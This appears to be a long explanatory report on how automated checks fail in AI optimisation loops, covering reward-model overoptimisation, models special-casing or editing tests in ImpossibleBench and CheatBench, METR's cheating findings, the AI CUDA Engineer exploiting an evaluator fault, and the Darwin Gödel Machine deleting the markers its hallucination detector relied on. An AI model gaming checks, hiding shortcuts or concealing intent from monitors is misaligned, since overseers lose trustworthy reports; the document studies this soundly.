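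An incomplete specification can do more damage. For example, if longer answers are usually better, a scoring model learns to reward length. That rule works for the range of lengths the model was trained on, but a loop that keeps optimising for the score will eventually produce answers that are long and bad. A program that handles only the listed test cases exploits the same kind of gap.

A candidate can also exploit the scoring itself by changing the tests or the measurement, or by obtaining the expected answers. Its score may then have no connection to the task. The AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes GPU programs, produced such cases in 2025. More test cases reduce noise, and a fuller specification fills gaps, but neither helps if the candidate can access the scorer.

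### The rise and fall of true quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic experiment on optimising against reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model's responses against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

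The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to this using a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original model's. When the proxy picks the best of n responses, the gold score follows

R = d(α − βd)

and under reinforcement learning it follows

R = d(α − β log d)

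Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Since the divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, the number of samples needed grows very fast with d. If the true score peaked at the best of 19, the gain would be gone at the best of about 8,000.

They chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. A larger language model did not over-optimise more, though they compared only two sizes. The simple noise described above can't make the gold score fall, so they attributed the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy had learned from.

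The gold model stands in for human judges but has the same basic architecture as the proxies, so the curve for real human judgement could look different. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also warns that its curves might break down for models that can manipulate the reward, which its own models were not expected to do.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model, when GPT-4's judgements stand in for quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticises earlier work for taking the proxy as given. It treats the amount of preference data and the distance a model may move as separate budgets, since the safe distance presumably depends on the data.

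### Rewards from tests and rules

A unit test has no learned preference for long answers, so developers have hoped that rewards from tests and rules would be less prone to this problem. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared such a reward with two learned substitutes. They trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on 374 short programming problems with three tests each. A program ran the tests in one version, while in the other two a language model read the code and predicted which tests would pass.

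| Source of the reward | Best score on new problems, tests run | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| Running the tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Prediction by a 30B model | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Prediction by a 4B model | 0.704 | 0.652 |

The 4B judge's reward kept rising while the real score fell, much as in the 2022 experiment. But each judge had only one run, and a decline alone doesn't prove exploitation. When Plesner and colleagues trained a Llama model on real test results, its score on new problems also fell, from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505.

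They also deliberately corrupted the real test results. In the main series, each time a problem came up, the trainer had probability p of inverting every result for the whole group of solutions. Late scores were within 1 point of clean training up to p = 20%, about 2 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40% and above. As with the random errors described earlier, the average adjustment shrinks but keeps its direction. The tolerance is less certain than it looks from the averages, because the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

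The pattern of errors matters as well as their rate. With 10% of results flipped in each case, inverting whole groups gave a best score of 0.891, and flipping single test results independently gave 0.854. Group inversion keeps or reverses the entire ranking of solutions, whereas independent flips scramble it. Most of these settings had only one or two runs.

How much does false acceptance cost compared with false rejection? If a is the rate of false acceptance and r the rate of false rejection, a right solution earns 1 − r on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

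J = 1 − a − r

In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad and colleagues argue that noise mostly slows learning while J is positive, and that training favours wrong answers when J is negative. Their programming experiments reproduced the boundary at zero. J weights the two errors equally, so a check with a = 10% and r = 30% is as good for training as one with the rates swapped. But the two checks give different results in a loop that keeps whatever passes. If 1% of candidates are right, 6.6% of the accepted ones are right under the first check and 2.9% under the second.

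No experiment in this section cleanly measures how much each type of error, false acceptance or false rejection, harms training. Plesner and colleagues tested unequal error rates, but their errors affected whole groups at once, so swapping the two rates leaves the training signal statistically unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the two rates separately and uses them in two corrections to the training. Both corrections improved reasoning under artificial and real verifier noise, and a lightweight appeals procedure estimated the false rejection rate during training.

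*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), by Zhu and Kang, reaches the opposite conclusion to Plesner and colleagues. They may disagree partly over what counts as noise. Zhu and Kang study wrong answer keys as well as faulty verifiers, and they rechecked their "wrong" labels because labels that are accidentally right would make noise look harmless. A wrong key also gives the same wrong verdict every time, so a model can learn to exploit it, which it can't do with random errors. Plesner and colleagues redrew their errors at each encounter and say that their controlled experiments don't cover persistent blind spots.

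### Tasks that only a shortcut can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures exploitation by making tests impossible to pass honestly, which removes the usual need to judge case by case whether a program passed legitimately. It alters the tests of two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short, self-contained problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software projects). A "one-off" change makes one test expect a wrong value, for instance that 7 is not prime. A "conflicting" change adds a test that contradicts another. The instructions give the written specification priority over the tests, so any pass must involve a shortcut.

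GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models mostly edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others left the tests unchanged and wrote code that detected the test case or interfered with how the test compared or tracked results.

Some of the benchmark's tasks have broken test files. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which uses the benchmark to study the effects of rewarding misbehaviour, leaves out 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because the alteration had broken the test file, for example by stopping it from compiling. A model that doesn't touch the tests can't pass those tasks, so including them probably makes the rates too low.

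Newer models still take shortcuts, but at very different rates. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three Claude models from the 5.5 series on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Sonnet passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku passed 2 of 120 (1.7%), so the rate did not consistently rise or fall with model strength. All the passes were on one-off tasks, where Sonnet's rate was 43%, and all came from special-casing the altered test. These figures come from one small lab using a different set of tools, so comparing them with GPT-5's 2.9% would give little evidence about progress.

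In 16 of the 55 shortcuts in Ghosh's study, the model wrote the special case into its first version, before running any test. A streak of failed tests predicted shortcuts no better than chance. This is some evidence against repeated failure being what leads models to take shortcuts. The models disclosed the special case every time they were asked for a report afterwards, but without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52 cases.

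An impossible task may not measure cheating, because a programmer who meets a contradictory test might reasonably change it and say so. A small model did this in nine of Ghosh's pilot runs. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes success look possible and plants a shortcut that conflicts with what the user evidently expects. In its mathematics tasks, an agent has to prove an open conjecture independently, and a background page links to a claimed proof. The agent is counted as cheating if it opens the proof, but not if it only notices the link.

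Across ten categories, the rates for nine current agents ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. An agent's rate in one kind of work was a poor guide to its rate in another. Opus 5.5 had a rate of 0% in software engineering but 62% in mathematical research, where no agent was below 52%. Some readers will consider consulting an existing proof ordinary research practice. The tasks frame the work as independent, but much of the result depends on agents inferring what that framing forbids. Phan and colleagues count attempts whether or not they succeed, so these are not rates of false acceptance.

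### One model, three time horizons

How an evaluation scores cheating can drastically change its headline result. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent set-up. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows.

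| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, which makes the highest figure hard to believe.

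Counting cheating as failure can underrate a model that would have succeeded honestly. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) gives an example from a set of 23 security tasks. With the ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks, only 8 of them without cheating. With one alternative prompt, it passed 20, all without cheating. With another, it never attempted to cheat but passed 14. The score of 8 was therefore a much better measure of how the model behaved under the ordinary prompt than of its ability. Across all the models, the average pass rate was 41.5% and the average honest pass rate was 26.1%.

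### What the remedies achieve

In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests had the clearest effect. It cut successful shortcuts to almost zero, because a model can't easily fit a program to cases it has never seen. It also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks, where visible tests help honest work too. Making the tests read-only instead restored those scores and stopped models from editing the tests, but didn't stop them from special-casing. Hidden tests can also leak through the scoring system. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol using intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite.

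Changes to the instructions are cheaper and sometimes nearly as effective.

| Change | Model and tasks | Shortcuts before | Shortcuts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt: stop and report flawed tests | GPT-5, conflicting LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| The same prompt | o3, conflicting LiveCodeBench | Over 85% | 33% |
| Option to flag the task for a person and stop | GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
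| The same option | o3, conflicting SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |
| "This session is recorded." | Sonnet 5.5, one-off LiveCodeBench | 22 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| An instruction not to special-case tests | Sonnet 5.5, one-off LiveCodeBench | 22 of 60 | 1 of 60 |

Neither the strict prompt nor Ghosh's added sentences measurably reduced honest passes. But the option to stop reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1, and in CheatBench one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated more after a reminder to submit its own work. An instruction also doesn't change the check, so if the loop later trains the model on test passes, code that special-cases the tests still earns full reward, and training may gradually undo the instruction's effect.

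Fresh data helps against a learned reward that has gone stale. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers retrained the reward model on new comparisons k times during optimisation. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up, the final true score rises by

β · d · log k

The fitted curve therefore predicts that going from one round to four helps as much as going from four to sixteen, but they did not test this over several rounds. The extra rounds would not reduce the losses from noise. They found that training a reward model once on four times as much data worked far better than going over the same data four times.

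When several checks are combined, their independence again matters most, and Ghosh's results show that a second check may add little. A language model acting as judge caught all 55 shortcuts. Fixed rules applied to a tamper-proof record of the agent's actions caught 27, all of which the judge also caught. The record is still useful, because a judge isn't really an external check if the agent can edit the evidence it reads. In a scripted demonstration, rewriting the agent's own transcript hid two actions from a simple stand-in for a judge that read it, but the tamper-proof record still showed them.

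Using a detector as a training signal can also make the detector less effective. Ghosh cites earlier work in which a monitor of a model's written reasoning caught far more exploits than a monitor of its actions alone. When the model was heavily optimised against the reasoning monitor, it learned to conceal its intent and kept exploiting. METR says the misbehaviour was still visible partly because OpenAI had refrained from training against the written reasoning.

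All these remedies assume that somebody has already written a check. In *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent writes one for each task. The agent sees the task and its starting files but no reference solution and no attempts. It also receives a description of the evidence the check will use, a library of unstated rules from fields such as banking and law, and nine principles, one of which is that a correct result must pass even if its form is unexpected.

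Zhang and colleagues compared the resulting verdicts with those of each benchmark's official verifier, after removing tasks and candidates on which the official verdict looked unreliable. Their measure is Cohen's κ,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected by chance, and a missing verdict counts as wrong. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, Veritas reached 0.79 against 0.73 for the strongest of seven ordinary coding agents using the same language model. If about half the candidates pass, that is agreement on 89% of them rather than 86%, or some five of the 166 candidates. Veritas also led on the three other benchmarks scored by running the result, by 0.03 to 0.08. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, however, OpenAI's own coding agent did better on all three benchmarks where they could compare the two.

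When the generated checks were wrong, they mostly rejected good work. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Official verifiers tended to make the opposite error and accept bad work. Rejecting good work is the safer error for a loop that keeps whatever passes, though the loop would lose many real improvements. More information made the checks even stricter unless it included the principles, and removing the principles cut agreement on τ²-bench from 0.79 to 0.25. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the checks inside a self-improvement loop. Most of the candidates in their tests were reference solutions, empty runs or deliberately damaged copies, and no generator had optimised any of them to pass.

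## Cases where a program scores each discovery

AI systems also search for new programs and mathematical objects, while another program scores every attempt. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) showed that a language model could make mathematical discoveries this way. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), extended the method to larger programs and to Google's computing systems. Anyone can verify some of the results exactly, but others depend on measurements that only Google can make.

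### How evolutionary program search works

Suppose a mathematician wants to connect 50 points with as many links as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four links. An ordinary search starts with a random network, adds or removes one link at a time, and keeps each change that raises the score. It often gets stuck at a mediocre network that no single change improves. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve instead change programs that build networks. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, use this example to explain why searching through programs can help. The best network, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, can be built by a short program, and many of the mediocre ones may not be.

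AlphaEvolve repeats the following cycle:

1. It picks some of the better programs from a database, which at first contains only a simple program that a person wrote.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores, a description of the problem and any advice from the user.
3. A language model proposes an edit to the code.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the new program, and an evaluator written by the user scores the result. This can happen in stages, with quick tests on small cases first and expensive tests only for programs that pass.
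5. The best correct programs go into the database for later rounds.

If the database kept only the highest-scoring programs, copies of one early success could soon fill it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to preserve variety. The system can divide the programs into separate populations, called islands, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

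FunSearch worked in much the same way on a smaller scale. Georgiev and colleagues reproduce a comparison from AlphaEvolve's original white paper:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to evaluate a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors or AI chips |
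| Language-model samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Quantities it can optimise | One | Several at once |

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions per dimension and no three points on a line. In eight dimensions, it found a cap set of 512 points; the previous record was 496. Any two points in the grid share a line with exactly one other point, so a program can check the result by confirming, for each of the 130,816 pairs in the set, that this third point is not also in the set. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists this among the first results on open problems from a language model.

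Georgiev and colleagues mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve search programs. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. A single slow call to the language model can thus start a fast search through millions of objects. The highest-scoring programs are often hard to understand, but only the objects they produce need to be checked.

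The language model can be fairly weak, because a bad proposal wastes only the time spent generating and testing it. On one easy problem, a cheap model beat the published record for a few dollars, though it needed about twice as many calls as a model that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

### What people supply

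A user gives AlphaEvolve a problem description, a starting program and an evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues usually prepared these in a few hours or less for each problem. But the first version of an evaluator may not express what the user wants. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve on mathematics, reports that experts spent many months finding hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

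Results also depend on the advice in the prompt. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem. In one experiment, they asked it for small *Nikodym sets* in a plane of q² points, where q is a perfect square. A set is Nikodym if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve could leave only about q log q points out of the set. When they told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, it soon came close to that number and eventually matched it.

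The experts could give that hint because the answer was already in the literature. For an open problem, nobody knows what is possible, so tests on solved problems may overestimate how well the system would do without help.

### Exact results and savings inside Google

AlphaEvolve's most easily verified result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Google DeepMind's 2025 white paper reports a method that takes 48.

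The scheme forms 48 products, each of a weighted sum of the first matrix's entries a and a weighted sum of the second's entries b. It then combines the products into the entries c of the answer:

m_r = (Σ u_ri a_i)(Σ v_rj b_j)

c_k = Σ w_rk m_r

Here r runs from 1 to 48, and i, j and k each run from 1 to 16. The scheme is correct exactly if, for every i, j and k,

Σ u_ri v_rj w_rk = 1 if the product a_i b_j belongs in c_k, and 0 otherwise

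where the sum is over r. That gives 16³ = 4,096 equations, which a computer can check in exact arithmetic almost instantly. Unlike a set of test matrices, they cover every possible input. Nobody has to trust Google, the language model or the program that found the coefficients.

The equations don't show whether 48 is a record. Abraham Waksman published a method in 1970 that needs only 46 multiplications for ordinary numbers, but it relies on ab equaling ba. That isn't generally true when the entries are matrices, so Waksman's method, unlike Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's, can't be applied to a large matrix block by block. Applied repeatedly to 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, AlphaEvolve's scheme would use about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. But the equations don't measure rounding error, or the additions and memory traffic that could still make the scheme slower.

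Measurements provide the evidence for AlphaEvolve's industrial results. When a machine in one of Google's data centres runs out of memory, its processors can sit idle. AlphaEvolve evolved a short scoring rule for assigning jobs to machines, using a simulator based on past workloads. Google then tested the rule on more recent workloads, put it into use and measured the effect. According to the white paper, the rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. A test in real use is stronger evidence than a simulation, but only Google has the data to confirm the figure.

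AlphaEvolve also found better ways to divide up matrix multiplications in a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. The white paper reports that, by Google's own measurements, this made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures are consistent if the kernel originally took about 5% of training time. Google used half of the matrix shapes it had collected from real use for the search and kept the other half for evaluation, which reduces the risk of overfitting.

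*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists circuit design and compiler-generated code among AlphaEvolve's other uses. In 2026, *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* extended the method to encryption that lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

Other groups have reproduced some of the gains with their own systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source program, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. This is good evidence that the method does not depend on Google's software or models. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the AlphaEvolve results came from Google's own runs, which had different computing budgets.

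### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Georgiev, Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short of it in others. They reported every problem they tried, even those they attempted only briefly, which makes the study more informative about failures than most accounts of AI discoveries.

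One of the improvements concerns *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction. The aim is to make them as small as possible in a finite grid with p points along each side, where p is a prime number. AlphaEvolve's score was the average size of its sets over many large primes, so a construction that worked for only one prime would do badly. For three dimensions, it found a construction with

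p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, this gives 53 of the 125 points, and listing the set confirms it. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms but a less precise remainder, so the improvement is small.

A score on many primes doesn't prove that the formula holds for all of them. Georgiev and colleagues asked Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, to derive and prove the formula, and they compared it with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case, they also used AlphaProof, a formal proof system, to turn the argument into a proof that Lean could check.

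In four dimensions, neither of these checks worked. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, which made it too hard for AlphaProof, and the formula gave only an approximate size, so there was no exact number to compare. The program still scored the candidates, but the mathematicians had to check the proof of the general result by hand, as they did in five dimensions.

For many of the problems, AlphaEvolve can improve only one of the two bounds. An explicit example can prove that the smallest Kakeya set has at most a certain size, but it can't prove that no smaller one exists. A correct record can therefore be far from the best possible answer, and other researchers have already improved on some of the results in the original white paper.

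AlphaEvolve did best when small improvements to a candidate produced small improvements in its score. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, the obvious score is the number of touching pairs, but this gives two cylinders that almost touch no more credit than two that are far apart. Georgiev and colleagues used a score based on distances instead, and the search became faster and more successful. They think AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

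AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited faults in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. Some faults came from checking a condition at only finitely many points. For example, if a function must never be negative but is tested only at 0, 1/1,000, 2/1,000 and so on, cos(2,000πx) passes because it equals 1 at all of these points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. In some experiments a cheap language model contributed to the score, and AlphaEvolve could exploit its unreliable answers too.

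In 2025, Tao described on his blog a task to find a polygon in which each corner is equally far from four others. The evaluator accepted distances that were equal up to a tiny numerical error, so AlphaEvolve placed many of the points almost on top of one another. Tao's remedies were to use either exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible error, and to assume the worst case in scoring when a measurement is uncertain. For the non-negative function, an evaluator could require the slope to stay within a limit L. If the test points are a distance h apart and the function is at least Lh/2 at each of them, it can't fall below zero in between.

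### The AI CUDA Engineer

The Japanese company Sakana AI learned of a similar fault only after announcing its results. On 20 February 2025, it released a system that translates PyTorch operations into GPU kernels and then evolves faster versions. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of the 250 tasks in the KernelBench benchmark. The reported median speed-up was 1.52 times on those 186 tasks and 1.34 times on all 250. The paper also claimed speed-ups of 50 times or more for a few operations.

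Outsiders could not reproduce the performance gains that Sakana AI claimed for its AI CUDA Engineer. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported that one of them examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let a kernel avoid the correctness check. Four days after the release, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reported the company's admission that evolutionary search can "find ways to trick the verification sandbox".

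Sakana then rebuilt the evaluation. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a revised system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times without the tasks that had known flaws. Some kernels had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Just five false results of 50 times among 200 tasks would raise the average by about 1.2.

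Many of the flaws were in the tasks. Some tasks used inefficient PyTorch code as the baseline, which made a large gain easy. Others produced numbers so small that an incorrect answer fell within the permitted error, or outputs that barely changed when the inputs did. KernelBench also tested each kernel on only one input configuration. Fixing the memory fault alone would have left all of these problems in place.

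The new benchmark varies the inputs and starting values, measures time in several ways and uses tasks closer to practical work. The best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's on this benchmark. Lange and colleagues then tested the kernels on matrix shapes not used in the search. The kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed advantage, while those for a more complex operation kept it.

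AI reviewers also screened the kernels, but only to decide which ones to test on a GPU. Three reviewers looked for different kinds of error and were right 73% to 82% of the time on small tuning sets. With their help, the share of valid kernels among those tested rose from 55–70% to 80–85%. Kernels still had to pass the GPU test to enter the archive, so a bad kernel that the reviewers accepted only wasted a test.

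Some of the bad kernels are still in circulation despite the correction. The original release included more than 17,000 kernels labelled "verified". When *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used Sakana's archive for comparison, it had to screen the kernels again. For each of 59 problems, it started with the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct and moved to slower ones until one passed review. This order made screening especially necessary, because a kernel that skips part of the work is likely to be among the fastest.

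### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The AI CUDA Engineer improves other programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the University of British Columbia, Sakana AI and others, rewrites its own code, and it replaces the proofs required by the Gödel machine with benchmark scores. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round:

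1. The system picks a parent from its archive of agents. High scores raise an agent's chance of selection, and having many offspring already lowers it.
2. The parent reads the records of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200. (These are the numbers for SWE-bench.)
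4. Every new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

Because of the last rule, the machine doesn't strictly count as verified self-improvement. The benchmark affects which agents have offspring but doesn't decide whether a change stays in the archive. The rule seems to help, since two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, and a version of the machine that always built on the latest agent did worse overall. The underlying language model never changed, and the improvements were in tools and working methods, such as replacing a few lines of a file instead of rewriting all of it, or writing several solutions and choosing one.

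After 80 rounds, the best agents did much better than the original on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages.

| Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, also used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
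| SWE-bench, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the language model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the language model | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The Polyglot figures show how much lower a score can be on tasks that weren't used for selection. The full benchmark has 225 tasks, including the 50 used for selection. If the evolved agent solved as many of those 50 in the full test as it did during selection, it solved about 29% of the other 175. Its gain on those 175 was then about 14 points, compared with 24 on the 50. Some of the difference could be because the agent was picked partly for a lucky score.

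The agent evolved on SWE-bench is better evidence of a general improvement, because it doubled the original agent's Polyglot score without any search on that benchmark. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench, 4.5 points, which is only nine tasks if that comparison also used 200.

The machine also made up test results. When its context grew very long, the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one case, it produced a convincing record of six passed tests that had never run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that this record became part of the context, so the agent later treated its changes as tested. The false results couldn't directly raise the benchmark scores, because the benchmark ran its own tests.

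Zhang and colleagues then asked the machine to fix the problem. They had the agent's code insert markers whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points for making no imitated calls and for using tools in every model call, and its score was averaged over three tasks. They hid the scoring code because agents exploited the score more often when they could see that code.

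In 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 by making real improvements. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. It removed the code that inserted the markers the detector relied on, although the instructions said not to change the markers. The detector could no longer find any imitated calls, but the model could still make them. Hiding the scoring code did not prevent this because the agent still controlled the evidence that the code read.

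The researchers noticed the trick because the archive recorded every change to every agent. Reading all the changes is practical in a small experiment, but it would take far longer in a system that makes thousands of them.

Later systems change how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by a measure of an agent's whole line of descent. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), hyperagents can also edit the procedure that modifies them. Such a system needs firmer separation between the code it may edit and the code and records used to judge it.

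### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives its models code that trains a small language model and asks them to make the code run faster. It reported a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic chose the task, ran the tests and published the results itself.

The comparison over time is probably more informative than either number alone, provided that the starting code and the rules stayed the same. A large speed-up is possible only if the original code is slow, and code for training commercial models has usually had years of tuning. AlphaEvolve's 1% reduction in Gemini's training time came from different models at a different company, but it suggests how much smaller the gains can be on a system that engineers have already optimised. Making code 52 times faster would also speed up research by less than that. If running experiments takes half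 of a project's time, even instant experiments would only double the project's speed.

### The missing failure rate

One verified example proves that a 48-multiplication scheme exists. But even many published examples would not show how often AlphaEvolve's evaluators accept something wrong, because companies and researchers choose which results to publish and probably check them more carefully before announcing them than the loop did when it accepted them.

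Two failure rates matter here. One is the share of problems on which a system makes no progress, and the other is the share of accepted candidates that are wrong. Georgiev and colleagues' list helps estimate the first, though they mostly chose problems they could score numerically. The second was not measured in any of these cases. Sakana reported results for every task on KernelBench's fixed list, but the published success rate was still unreliable because the check was faulty.

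To estimate the second rate, someone would have to take a random sample of everything a loop accepted and apply a stricter check. If every candidate in a random sample of 300 were right, the error rate would be below 1% with 95% confidence. Finding no errors in a company's 300 best results would not establish that limit for the rest.

Companies' internal work is even harder to judge. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders see only what the laboratories publish and so miss the most advanced work in particular. They use Anthropic's essay on self-improvement as a framework for their survey, not as evidence.

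The choice of field also makes these cases unrepresentative. Cao and Yang argue that AI discovery has advanced fastest where checks are automatic and need few resources, and where somebody has already set the standard of success. AlphaEvolve can try thousands of wrong proposals because testing each one takes only seconds or hours of computing. If each test took a month in a laboratory, running the same search one test at a time would take centuries.

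## Cases where a machine checks a proof

AlphaEvolve's evaluator could measure a Kakeya construction for many primes, but only a proof covers every prime. AI systems now write formal proofs in bulk. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, noted in September that people can leave the Lean code to AI, and that Anthropic's full formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem the week before had "hardly caused a stir". Since the machine already checks that a proof's steps are valid, the harder question is often what the proof establishes.

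### A theorem in two lines

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with the statement on the first line and the proof on the second:

```
theorem flip_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The statement takes any two propositions, p and q, and an assumption h that both are true. The claim, which comes after the last colon, is that q and p are both true. Since h is a pair, a proof of p followed by a proof of q, the proof only has to swap the two parts.

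Lean treats each proposition as a type of data and each proof as a program that produces data of that type. This link between logic and programming, called the Curry–Howard correspondence, underpins proof assistants, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. To check the theorem, the kernel works out the type of the second line, ⟨h.2, h.1⟩. Since h.2 has type q and h.1 has type p, the pair has type q ∧ p, as the statement requires. The kernel would reject ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ because its type is p ∧ q.

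Most of Lean lies outside the kernel. The elaborator, which is much larger than the kernel, translates shorthand written by people and AI models into the kernel's minimal language, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains. In this example, it replaces the angle brackets with the full name of the rule for building a pair. A bug in the elaborator can't get an invalid proof past the kernel, because the kernel checks the translation. But the elaborator also translates the theorem's statement, so somebody should check that the kernel receives the intended theorem.

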